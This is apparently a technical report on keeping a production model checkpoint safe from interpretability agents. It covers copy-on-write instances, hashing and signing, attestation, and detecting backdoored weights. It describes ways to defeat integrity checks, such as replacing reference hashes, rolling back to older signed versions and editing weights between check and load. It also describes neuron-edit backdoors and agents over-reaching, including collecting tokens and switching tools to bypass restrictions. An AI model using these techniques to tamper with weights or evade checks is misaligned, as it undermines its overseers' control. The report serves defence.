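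The method works partly because these models are unusually easy to interpret. Their training data all concerned one narrow subject, and traces of it appeared even when the models processed unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data for some of the false-fact models, none of their agents reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. No agent in the study had access to the weights, so the study shows that limited access was enough for this task, but not whether weight access would have helped. Fine-tuning the 33 models was itself fourth-level work.

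### Would deeper access help?

Tools that read activations have done much worse on behaviour that models pick up in ordinary training. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested them with a system called CHIVE. It looks for surprising behaviour in a model's answers, then has an agent edit the prompt and measure which edits make the behaviour stop. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

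The researchers then gave a second agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this agent could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. There were three such tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
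- a sparse autoencoder with labelled features

None of the tools improved the agent's score, which was the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim above a false one (guessing gives 0.5). Over 1,294 claims, the agent scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. Allowing ten calls instead of five made no difference. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link between them for only 0.6% of the claims where there was one.

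This doesn't prove that agents need write access. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because an agent that could intervene might nearly run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. No agent in the study could edit weights either. The result covers three read-only tools on one kind of question, and most of the behaviours had fairly simple causes. It also doesn't show that activations are useless, since Minder and colleagues' agent benefits from them on models with a narrow, implanted habit.

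Karvonen and colleagues offer several explanations. Activations may be inherently incomplete evidence about causes, so an agent would need access to the weights or the circuits they form. Or the activations may contain the information but the tools fail to extract it, or the agents may need better instructions. Only the first explanation is a reason to give the agent deeper access, and even then it would need to read the weights but not change them. A read-only file is enough for that, although an agent that can read all the weights may also be able to copy them out.

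Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking causal claims with experiments that modify the prompt or the activations. Both are possible on a shared model with fixed weights. This evidence suggests that a laboratory has more reason to let its agents intervene during a run than to give them write access to the weights by default. It can reserve writable copies for experiments that study edited or retrained weights.

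## How does a copy-on-write model instance work?

A copy-on-write instance reads everything from the base until the agent changes something. The system then copies only the piece that contains the change. These private copies make up the instance's delta, whose size depends on how large the pieces are. An operating system copies memory in pages, usually 4 KB each. A file system copies whole files or disk blocks, and model software can copy single tensors or store something smaller.

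### Copying memory pages

A process is a running program with its own memory. For each process, the operating system keeps a page table, which records where each page of that memory sits in physical memory. On Linux, a process can call `fork` to create a copy of itself. The original is called the parent and the copy is called the child. The two "run in separate memory spaces", according to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, but at first they share the same physical pages. If the child then edits a weight, the following happens:

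1. At the fork, the kernel (the core of the operating system) has already marked the shared pages as read-only for both processes.
2. The child tries to write. The processor finds the page marked read-only and hands control to the kernel.
3. The kernel copies that one page, points the child's page table to the copy and allows writing there.
4. The child repeats the write, which now succeeds. The parent still sees the old page.

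The fork itself takes only the time and memory needed to duplicate the page tables, according to Debian's manual. A 140 GB model fills about 34 million pages. At 8 bytes per entry, its page table takes about 270 MB, or 0.2% of the model's size.

A program can also map a file into memory and read it as if it were memory, with the kernel loading each page when the program first needs it. Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)* describes two modes. In a private mapping, the program's changes go to copies that other processes can't access, and the file stays the same. In a shared mapping, changes are visible to other processes and the kernel writes them to the file.

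- A program can make a private, writable mapping of a file that it may only read. A shared, writable mapping fails unless the program has opened the file for writing. A laboratory can therefore give the agent read permission only, and the agent can still edit weights in memory.
- A mapping keeps its mode when the process forks. If the parent mapped the checkpoint as shared and writable, an edit by the child changes the file itself.
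- The manual leaves open whether a private mapping reflects later changes to the file. If someone overwrites the base during an experiment, the instance could end up running on a mixture of old and new weights. A new version of the model therefore needs new files, and the old ones have to stay unchanged while any instance uses them.

When the process ends, the kernel removes its mappings and the private pages disappear.

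### Copying files

Memory mapping doesn't protect the original checkpoint if an agent saves an edited one under the same name. An overlay file system does, by placing a writable layer on top of a read-only one and merging them into the single folder the agent sees.

AgentFS, an open file system for AI agents, stores changes in an upper layer and leaves the base untouched. According to Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays*, a read checks the upper layer first and then the base. The first write to a file copies it into the upper layer, where the change is made. A deletion adds a marker to the upper layer that hides the file. If an agent deletes an entire project, the project disappears from the agent's view, but all the original files remain in the base. Linux has its own version, OverlayFS, whose lower layer doesn't have to be writable, according to the Linux kernel documentation. A laboratory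 can therefore keep the base on read-only storage.

Copying whole files is wasteful for checkpoints, because changing one weight in a 4.7 GB checkpoint file adds 4.7 GB to the upper layer. In OverlayFS, opening the file for writing triggers the copy, even if the program then changes nothing. Turso's example of a 10 GB project, where 1 MB of changes adds only about 1 MB, applies when the changed files are small.

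Some file systems can avoid copying a whole file when only part of it changes. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts an overlay on XFS, a Linux file system that lets two files share disk blocks. The copied file initially shares every block with the original, and an edit duplicates only the 4 KB blocks it overwrites. On ext4, another common Linux file system, the same overlay copies the whole file.

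Block sharing only helps if the editing tool changes the file in place. Common model libraries save a checkpoint by rewriting all of its files in full. After such a save, the upper layer holds a complete second copy of the model, even if the agent changed only one matrix.

### Storing only the changed tensors

Model software can avoid that problem by leaving the base checkpoint files unchanged and storing the changes separately, in a delta. The simplest delta contains the name of one matrix and its new values. The software loads that matrix from the delta and everything else from the base checkpoint.

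A low-rank adapter stores a change to a weight matrix as two smaller matrices. If a matrix *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, a change of rank *r* is a product Δ*W* = *UV*, where *U* is *m* by *r* and *V* is *r* by *n*. The delta therefore takes *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *mn*, which is fewer when *r* is small. As with a rank-one edit, the software can add *U*(*Vx*) to the layer's output during the run, where *x* is the layer's input.

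For example, an 8,192 by 28,672 matrix has about 235 million weights and takes 470 MB at 2 bytes per weight. A rank-one update to it has 8,192 + 28,672 = 36,864 numbers and takes 74 KB. A rank-16 adapter takes 1.2 MB, and an adapter stays smaller than the full matrix up to rank 6,371.

An adapter can reproduce an edit exactly only if the edit has low rank. Pruning many scattered weights usually produces a high-rank change, even if those weights are a small fraction of the total. In that case, a list of the changed positions and their new values is more compact than an adapter.

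### Why GPU memory needs something else

Large models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory and page tables, managed by the GPU maker's driver. When a program loads a model, it copies the weights from ordinary memory to GPU memory. Edits to the GPU's copy bypass the processor's page table, where `fork` marked pages as read-only, so the kernel doesn't detect the edits and copies nothing.

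This protects the checkpoint, since an edit on the GPU can't reach the file unless the agent saves it. But two processes that load the same 70-billion-weight model each fill 140 GB of GPU memory. Forking a process that has already loaded the model doesn't avoid the second copy, because with Nvidia's software, a child forked after its parent has started using the GPU can't use the parent's GPU state. PyTorch stops with an error, and the recommended fix is to start a fresh process. Processes can share GPU memory by passing each other a handle to it, but then one process's write changes what the others read. Some newer machines let the GPU use the main processor's page tables, though a laboratory can't assume this for a model held in the GPU's own memory.

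A laboratory has three practical options.

- **Give every instance its own GPUs.** This separates experiments best and costs most. With GPUs of 80 GB, one instance needs two, so 20 simultaneous instances need 40.
- **Let experiments take turns.** Each one loads the base afresh onto the same GPUs and ends before the next begins. The price is waiting time.
- **Run a server that holds the base once.** The server keeps every experiment's replaced tensors or adapter next to the base and applies the right one to each request.

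In the third option, the server software does the copy-on-write itself. Twenty replaced matrices of 470 MB each take 9.4 GB, so they fit on two GPUs with the base model. That leaves about 10 GB of the 160 GB for activations and cached states, which is tight. Using twenty rank-one adapters instead would leave almost 20 GB. NDIF already lets its users simulate rank-one edits on a shared model.

### Sharing inside the agent's own process

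One shortcut is to do all of this in the agent's notebook, where the agent loads the base model once and creates several model objects that share every tensor except the ones it wants to edit. PyTorch allows this, and it saves as much memory as the server does.

Sharing tensors between copies works only if all code creates a new tensor instead of changing a shared one. If one line overwrites a shared tensor in place, it alters every copy and the loaded base. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the training procedure from updating them, and other code can still write to them. The process can also mark its own memory as read-only, so that a stray write crashes the program. This helps against accidents, but any code in the same process has the same permissions and can make the memory writable again.

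This kind of sharing is only a convention unless something outside the agent's process controls writes to the base model. The kernel can block writes because the agent's account has no write permission on the file, or a server can offer no operation that changes the base. Switching tools, as Goodfire's agents did, doesn't get around file permissions if both tools run under the same restricted account.

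Sharing tensors within a single disposable instance is still a reasonable way to save memory, because a mistake there can spoil at most one experiment.

### What 20 experiments cost

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 140 GB, stored in 30 files of about 4.7 GB. Each of 20 experiments makes a rank-one edit to one 8,192 by 28,672 matrix, which lies within a single file.

| What the system stores for each edit | One experiment | 20 experiments | Total with the base |
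|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the model | 140 GB | 2,800 GB | 2,940 GB |
| A copy of the changed file | 4.7 GB | 94 GB | 234 GB |
| Copies of the changed pages or blocks | 470 MB | 9.4 GB | 149 GB |
| A rank-one delta | 74 KB | 1.5 MB | 140 GB |

The page-level figure is as large as the matrix because a rank-one edit normally changes almost every number in it, and so touches all of its roughly 115,000 pages. Editing a few neurons can copy much less data, depending on how the matrix is laid out. If the software stores it row by row, each row fills 14 pages, so changing one row copies 57 KB. A column has only 8,192 numbers, but each is on a different page, so changing one column copies 34 MB.

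Full retraining removes the saving. A page holds 2,048 weights, and the system copies the whole page if any of them changes. If training altered just 1% of the weights, spread evenly over the model, a given page would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of staying unchanged. Practically every page and file would need a private copy, and 20 retrained models would take the same 2,940 GB as full copies. Agents can keep most of the saving by training low-rank adapters instead, but then they are studying a different kind of training.

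Copy-on-write saves space but adds no protection. A full copy protects the original just as well if the agent has no write access to the original. A full copy is arguably safer, since it contains no reference to the shared files that an agent could follow by mistake. A laboratory that can run a model of this size can probably afford 2,800 GB of disk, and one with only a few experiments may prefer full copies because they are simpler. Copy-on-write is more useful when hundreds of agents work at once or when GPU memory is the scarce resource.

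### Systems that already do part of this

Several research groups have built copy-on-write environments so that an AI agent can try different solutions to a task and undo the bad ones. They designed these environments for ordinary files and programs, not for model weights.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system that gives each attempt its own branch. Creating a branch took between 292 and 317 microseconds, whether the base held 100 files or 10,000, because BranchFS only creates an empty folder for the changes. Discarding 1 MB of changes took 0.89 milliseconds.

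Editing a checkpoint would take much longer than creating a branch, because BranchFS copies a whole file when an agent first changes it. At 719 MB per second, the fastest write speed Wang and Zheng measured, copying a 4.7 GB file would take about 6.5 seconds, roughly 20,000 times as long as creating the branch. They consider whole-file copying acceptable because agents mostly work with small and medium-sized files. They also plan a system call that would isolate processes as well as files, but have not yet implemented it.

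DeltaBox, the system by Dong and colleagues, saves files and running processes together. It saves the files by freezing the current writable layer and putting an empty one on top. It saves the process by forking it and keeping the child frozen as a template. To go back, it kills the current process, restores the old stack of layers and forks the template again.

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox by replaying sessions in which an agent searched for software repairs, with about 26 saves and 28 returns each. Saving took an average of 10.83 milliseconds and returning took 1.86. E2B, a sandbox that saves whole virtual machines, took 1,072 and 425 milliseconds. DeltaBox is faster because little changes between saves. An average step altered 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files. The fast method works only if the process has a single thread when it forks. A notebook with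 a model on a GPU usually has several, so DeltaBox would have to restore it from an image on disk.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves files through the ZFS file system and processes through CRIU, a tool that writes a running process to disk. It also handles changes to remote services outside the sandbox, such as databases, by logging how to undo each supported change and rejecting requests that it can't make reversible. Planarian added 1 to 3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks. With 8 GB of state, its incremental snapshots were 74 times faster for memory and 231 times faster for files than a baseline that exported everything each time, partly because that baseline was slow. Compared with CRIU's own incremental method, Planarian was 11 times faster on the first snapshot after a return to an earlier state.

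StateFork, from Columbia University's DAPLab, is a common interface to many such systems, including containers, virtual machines and the lab's own Waypoint. The lab points out that saving a Docker container keeps the files but loses running programs and the terminal's state. On a set of command-line tasks, 20 independent attempts solved under 30% in more than two hours, and an agent that searched with Docker did about as well. With Waypoint, the same search method reached that level in under 10 minutes.

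For interpretability work, the lost state would include the loaded model and every variable in the notebook. Resetting only the files is a worse mistake, because the running process still holds the edited weights and the agent may take them for the original. Dong and colleagues warn about such mismatches and restore files and memory together. With a disposable instance, it is simpler to discard both.

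None of these systems is described as copying GPU memory on write. In DeltaBox's tests, the GPUs ran the agents' language models outside the sandbox. A laboratory would have to combine a file overlay with one of the three GPU arrangements above. It would also gain little from branching in under a millisecond, because loading the model takes far longer. Even at 8,800 MB per second, the fastest speed measured in Wang and Zheng's tests, loading 140 GB would take about 16 seconds. That speed was measured on a 50 MB file that was probably already in memory, so a real checkpoint would load more slowly.

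### Removing the commit step

When an attempt succeeds, BranchFS can commit it, writing its changes back to the parent and invalidating the competing branches. Coding agents need this to keep their successful work, but a protected checkpoint must not allow it, because it would let an interpretability agent's experiment change the base model directly.

The laboratory has to prevent the agent from committing, not just tell it not to. BranchFS accepts the commit command through a command-line tool or a control file inside the file system itself, so the laboratory has to remove the agent's access to both. Keeping the checkpoint on read-only storage adds a second safeguard, because a commit then cannot change the stored files.

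The other systems save, restore and fork states, but none is described as writing a branch back to its parent. Planarian labels some snapshots "committed", but this only means that it captured every part successfully. AgentFS comes closest to what a laboratory needs. Turso's documentation for AgentFS suggests listing the differences after a session, then either applying the changes by hand or deleting the session. If an edit made in a disposable instance were worth keeping, the laboratory would export it as a delta and submit it for separate approval.

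### The life of an instance

A small controller program manages each instance from outside. It runs under its own account, and the agent can't change it or give it any commands except the few the agent needs.

1. **Verify the base.** The controller checks the hashes of the checkpoint files against a trusted record. It can do this once for many instances, provided that the storage stays read-only in between.
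2. **Attach the base.** The controller makes the base the read-only lower layer and adds an empty upper layer with a size limit. A limit of 1 GB leaves room for one replaced matrix but stops the agent from saving a second full model. Wang and Zheng note that a full disk causes write errors in BranchFS, so a retraining experiment needs a limit that fits the whole model.
3. **Run the experiment.** A new process starts under an account that can read the base and write only to the upper layer. It loads the weights onto the GPU, and the agent does its work there.
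4. **Export declared results.** Before the run, the researcher lists which files may leave, with their types and maximum sizes. One steering vector of 8,192 numbers takes 16 KB, so a 5 GB file with that name should not pass. After the agent's processes have stopped, the controller copies the listed files out and leaves everything else behind.
5. **Destroy the rest.** The controller deletes the upper layer, temporary files, cached states and any saved snapshots, and frees the GPU memory.

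The processes have to stop before the controller deletes anything, because Linux keeps the contents of a deleted file for as long as a process has it open. A laboratory that wants disposable instances also has to delete each instance's snapshots, which are easy to overlook. DeltaBox, for example, keeps frozen processes and writes memory images to disk so that an agent can return to an earlier state, and each of these can contain edited weights.

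GPU memory also has to be cleared. When a tensor is deleted, PyTorch usually keeps its memory in a pool inside the process until the process ends. Ending the process returns the memory to the driver, but a cautious laboratory would also overwrite it or reset the GPU before the next experiment. On a shared server the process keeps running, so the server must delete the experiment's delta and every cached state computed with it.

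Destroying an instance can't undo anything the agent has already sent elsewhere. DeltaBox doesn't reverse remote changes, and Planarian can reverse only the ones it has prepared an undo step for. Most experiments on a model's internals don't need an outside connection once the base is in place, so the controller can start the instance without one.

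## How is it shown that the production checkpoint is unchanged?

Read-only permissions should prevent changes to the production checkpoint, but someone can set them wrongly, so a laboratory can also test for changes directly. It computes a hash of the checkpoint when it approves the model and compares it with a hash computed later.

### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of a 140 GB checkpoint changes about half of the hash's bits.

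*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two properties that make these functions useful for security. Finding two inputs with the same hash is extremely difficult (collision resistance), and so is finding an input that produces a given hash (preimage resistance). An ordinary checksum can catch a damaged download, but it has neither property, so someone who knows the formula can alter a file and then adjust a few other bytes until the checksum matches the original.

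If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, they are identical for all practical purposes, so comparing hashes can rule out even a tiny edit. Benchmarks can't do this, as Zeng and colleagues showed with their backdoored models. But a matching hash doesn't show who computed the reference hash or whether someone has replaced it since.

### Whole files, tensors or chunks

A laboratory can hash each file, each tensor or each fixed-size chunk of a checkpoint. The table uses the same 140 GB model in 30 files and assumes it has about 720 tensors, which is typical for a model with 80 layers.

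| Unit | Number of hashes | Size of the hashes | What the hashes reveal about an edit | If someone splits the model into different files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 30 | 960 bytes | The 4.7 GB file that contains it | All hashes change |
| Tensor | About 720 | 23 KB | The matrix | Hashes stay the same |
| 4 MiB chunk | About 33,400 | 1.1 MB | The 4 MiB piece | Most hashes change |

A Merkle tree combines the chunk hashes into one 32-byte hash, the root, which depends on every weight in the model. The software hashes each chunk, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Each round roughly halves the number of hashes. A model with 33,400 chunks needs 16 rounds, since 15 can handle at most 32,768.

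A machine with a trusted copy of the root can check a single chunk without the rest of the model. It hashes the chunk, combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each of the 16 levels, and compares the final value with the root. The proof therefore consists of 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

The tree also helps locate an edit. The 470 MB matrix from the earlier example fills exactly 112 chunks, or touches 113 if it starts in the middle of one. The software finds them by comparing the old and new roots, then following only the branches that differ. This takes roughly 250 comparisons instead of 33,400.

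The software still has to read and hash all 140 GB to build the new tree. Checking a random sample would be faster, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain why it is weak against small edits. If *m* of *N* chunks have changed and the checker tests *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one changed chunk is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

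where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Testing 1,000 of the 33,400 chunks finds the 112-chunk edit about 97% of the time. An edit to one row of the matrix changes only 57 KB, which normally lies within one chunk, and the same sample finds it 3% of the time.

A full check is practical for a checkpoint that rarely changes. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, depending on the hash function. At that speed, 140 GB would take about seven minutes, and hashing the 30 files in parallel would be faster.

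### Signing the hashes

A digital signature shows who vouched for the hashes. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An agent that replaced both the checkpoint and its reference hash couldn't produce a valid signature for the new hash without the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

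1. The signing program hashes every file in the release. These can include the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and even datasets.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so a single signature covers every file.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files untouched.
5. Before using the model, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

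Signing only the weights leaves a model's other files unprotected. Many models come with a template that adds text around each user's message, and changing this template can alter the model's behaviour without changing any weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that public model hubs rarely sign templates and configuration files, and recommends signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs.

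In a laboratory, the signer should be a release service that the interpretability agents can't control. The format accepts several kinds of keys, including a company's own certificates. It also supports Sigstore, an open system for signing software, which can replace the long-lived private key with a login. The release service proves its identity to a login provider and receives a short-lived certificate for a temporary key. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* specifies which identity and login provider to expect, so it rejects a signature from another valid account, such as an agent's.

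Signing with a login instead of a key file removes the risk that the file is stolen, but the login token then needs the same protection. Over-eager agents have collected such tokens before, so the release service's token should never be on a machine where agents work. Gan and Ghodsi's software copies the private key into GPU memory to speed up signing, which would be a poor choice on GPUs that agents also use.

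### How a public log exposes a replaced signature

If an insider or an agent obtains the signing key, it can sign an altered checkpoint, and the signature will be valid. A transparency log, such as Sigstore's Rekor, makes this visible. The operator can add entries to the log, but nobody can change or remove them unnoticed.

Recipients accept a signature only with proof that it is in the log, so the attacker must publish the signature there or recipients will reject the model. The laboratory watches the log for entries under its own identity and can raise an alarm if it finds one it didn't make. This works only if somebody is watching, and the alarm may come after someone has loaded the altered model.

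The log is a Merkle tree with one entry per leaf, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a given signature takes only 20 hashes. If the operator rewrites an old entry, the root changes. According to *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), this protection depends on preserving the roots and exporting them outside the log. A laboratory that doesn't want to publish its release schedule can run a private log, but it should regularly send the root to an outside party. Otherwise, an administrator could rewrite both the log and its only saved root.

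Liu and Tsai say that NVIDIA was signing the models in its NGC catalogue by 2026. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Both distribute models to the public, but a laboratory could use the same tools between its training and serving teams. Outsiders would see no sign of this if the laboratory used a private log.

### When the agent can write to the reference

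The simplest way to defeat a hash check is to replace the expected hash. If that hash is in a text file next to the checkpoint, an agent that can overwrite one can probably overwrite both. The program that checks the signature should therefore keep the trusted public key, or the expected identity, under an account that agents can't use. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how models are made, stores known-good values in a transparency log for verifiers to compare against.

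If the laboratory has signed many versions, the checker needs a record of which one should be in production, as well as a valid signature. Otherwise, someone could replace the current checkpoint with an older one that has a known flaw without being detected, because the older one's signature is still valid.

Immutable storage prevents the production checkpoint from being overwritten. Some cloud storage services can lock a file until a set date, and in the strictest mode even the account's administrator can't change or delete it before then. Content-addressed storage uses the hash of each file as its address. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that any change to the data produces a different address. An edited model therefore can't replace the original at the same address. The laboratory still needs a short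 record of which address is in production, and it should sign that record, because an agent that could change it could switch models without changing any weights.

### When the file changes between the check and the load

If a server verifies a checkpoint at noon and loads it at one o'clock, someone could change it in between. Even with no delay, a program that reads the file once to hash it and again to load it could receive different data the second time. Spoczynski and Melara add that the data could also change on its way from the main processor to the GPU.

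Read-only storage closes most of this gap. A Linux feature called dm-verity can also check the data on a read-only disk as it is read. It compares each 4 KB block with a Merkle tree of hashes when a program requests it, and the read fails if the block has changed. For a 140 GB checkpoint, the tree takes up about 1.1 GB. The same disk can serve as the lower layer of disposable instances, so each experiment would also start from verified data.

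Gan and Ghodsi hash the weights after they have reached GPU memory. They argue for checking a model before every use because insiders can alter it after release, and cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. Their fastest method hashed models 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU did. The 269-fold speedup was for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions to speed up, the largest speedup was 52-fold, for GPT2-XL on an A100 GPU. Signing one hash took another 9 milliseconds.

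Hashing must also use little extra memory, because the example model already fills 140 of the 160 GB on its two GPUs. One of Gan and Ghodsi's methods first copies the weights into a single block, which takes as much extra memory as the model itself. Their fastest method hashes the weights in place and needed only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL, or 0.6% of the model's size. At that rate, the example model would need about 0.9 GB extra.

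Checking the weights in GPU memory requires its own reference values. A checkpoint file's hash also covers the file's headers and layout, which aren't in GPU memory, so the release service must hash and sign the tensors separately. The laboratory must also trust the program that computes the hash, because an agent able to edit that program could make it return the expected value.

### When weights change in memory

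A model can also change after passing every check at loading. The most likely cause is software with write access to the serving process, such as a debugging tool, but hardware faults could also be responsible. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can cause such faults in an NVIDIA GPU's memory and change a model's weights. Error-correcting memory prevented that attack, but OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, warned in an August 2026 security notice that a newer attack can overwhelm the correction.

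The remedy that needs the fewest resources is to rehash the weights in memory at intervals. Spoczynski and Melara's example configuration does so every 30 seconds. The server may use altered weights until the next check, which won't detect the change if an attacker restores the originals first.

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking weights every time the chip reads them from outside memory. It uses a secret key to hide a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of each group of 512 weights. The chip may start calculating once a group and the one after it pass, but no result leaves the chip until a stronger check has covered the whole segment of 32 groups. For a model with 500 million weights, this added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design that stores its checks separately. Mean perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose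 by less than 0.4%.

These are tests of a hardware design, and no laboratory can turn the feature on in its existing GPUs. Embedding the checks also changes the weights slightly, so the protected copy no longer matches the hash of the signed checkpoint.

Hardware attestation can also show that the server is running the approved software. A chip in the server hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. A verifier compares the signed hash with the expected value and can withhold the key that decrypts the weights if the two differ. The approved software then hashes the weights and reports that hash. The chip also isolates the running program's memory so that other software on the machine can't write to it.

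Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support this kind of isolation. In October 2025, Spoczynski and Melara's design could hash weights on the GPU on Intel's platform, but its hardware attestation depended on an upcoming extension called TDX Connect. Attestation identifies the program that started, so the report still looks correct if a bug in that program lets someone alter the weights.

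### When the serving copy has different bytes

Servers often run a converted copy of the checkpoint. Some conversions only rearrange the weights, for example by splitting each matrix across several GPUs. This changes the file hashes but not the weight values, so a verifier can split the signed checkpoint the same way and check that the pieces are identical to the server's.

Quantisation is harder to verify. It stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, and the result depends on small rounding decisions. Liu and Tsai studied the 200 most downloaded repositories of quantised models in GGUF, a popular format. Of the 198 that met their criteria, none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion under the study's rules. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the software environment.

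They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. The published descriptions omitted the precision used for each tensor and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. The setting that gives consistent results raised perplexity by 0.06% in one test, too little to distinguish from chance.

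The converter may also use calibration data, which shows how important each weight is. Liu and Tsai recomputed this data for one model from the same text and got values that differed by about 0.005%. This difference changed 141 of the quantised model's 335 tensors, so the laboratory has to keep the original calibration file and sign its hash.

Accepting a near match would be risky. In a model with 1.1 billion weights in the main 4-bit format, Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small random edits could be mistaken for legitimate differences between environments. They also made a much smaller, targeted edit, slightly changing the stored vector for a single word. This changed the model's answer to two of three test prompts, and none of their statistical tests detected the edit.

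Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever converts the model sign a manifest of all the inputs, including the source weights, settings, software environment and calibration file. Independent parties then repeat the conversion and publish whether their results match. A laboratory that converts its own models can record the inputs more easily than an outsider can reconstruct them. But the experiments covered only one program running on CPUs, and methods that quantise on GPUs may not give repeatable results. For those methods, they suggest attesting the conversion instead.

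### Checking the served answers

A laboratory can also test whether the model's answers could have come from the approved weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which a verifier gives a trusted copy of the model each prompt along with the answer the user received. The verifier then scores how well each word fits what the trusted copy would have produced with the same settings. A consistently poor fit points to different weights, the wrong precision or changed sampling settings. The check doesn't depend on file formats, so it also works for converted copies.

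The main drawback is the computation needed to run the model again, which a laboratory can limit by checking a small sample of requests. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes an alternative in which the server commits to its intermediate results and the verifier checks selected layers without running the whole model. It reports that producing a proof takes 30% less time, and checking one takes 85% less, than with a method based on the last layers' activations.

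Output checks are better at catching the wrong model than at catching a hidden backdoor. Without the trigger, the backdoored models made by Zeng and colleagues gave almost the same word probabilities as the originals, so checking ordinary requests would reveal little. If a sampled request contained the trigger, the planted command would stand out because the trusted copy would assign it a very low probability. But if an attacker used the trigger only once, that request could easily be missed by the sampling.

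### What was signed in the first place

All these checks compare a model with an approved original, so they cannot detect a backdoor planted before the release service signed the checkpoint. Every hash would match, the signature would be valid, and attestation would confirm that the server had loaded the signed weights.

Even an honest conversion can produce a malicious model. Liu and Tsai cite earlier research on models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once someone quantises them. Repeating the conversion reproduces the malicious copy exactly. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise developers to audit weights before deployment and to monitor later updates.

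If a laboratory's interpretability agents have already had write access to a checkpoint, signing it now would include any changes they made in the signed version. The laboratory should first compare the checkpoint with a copy from before the agents had access, such as an offline backup or the final output of the training run.

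## Can a tampered model be recognised by inspecting it?

Current inspection methods can't reliably recognise a tampered model. They catch many backdoors of the kinds they were designed to find, but they raise false alarms and miss backdoors built to evade them. How well they work also depends heavily on whether the inspector has the original weights. If inspection were reliable, a laboratory would have less need to isolate its agents, because it could let them write to a shared checkpoint and inspect the result before anyone used it.

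### Inspecting a checkpoint on its own

Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors by editing a few neurons, and also tested whether AI agents could find such edits without the original model. They collected 114 edited variants of three models and 103 unedited public checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each examined every checkpoint in a fresh session of up to two hours. The agents could read the weights and run the model, but had no hint about the trigger, the hidden command or the location of the edit. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

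| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra wrongly flagged only one of the 103 unedited checkpoints as edited. But it never gave a clean verdict, so a laboratory couldn't use it to approve a checkpoint. Opus 5.5 gave 143 clean verdicts, but 47 of them were for edited checkpoints. Each auditor examined each checkpoint once, so the study doesn't show how much verdicts vary between attempts.

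The researchers also built a statistical detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights in one layer. It combines five measurements, two based on how a language model recognised the edits and three based on knowledge of how the attack works. They fitted the detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

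With only the first two measurements, the detector found the same share of edits but flagged 32.3% of the clean checkpoints. The lower false-positive rate therefore depends on knowing the attack. The test was also fairly easy, because the edited checkpoints used for fitting and testing were variants of the same three models. Zeng and colleagues did not test the detector on other kinds of edits.

### Why most alarms would be false

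Even a detector that finds 91.4% of edits can be nearly useless for screening if tampering is rare. Suppose a laboratory scans 100,000 checkpoints, and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor.

- Of the 100 checkpoints with a backdoor, the detector flags about 91.
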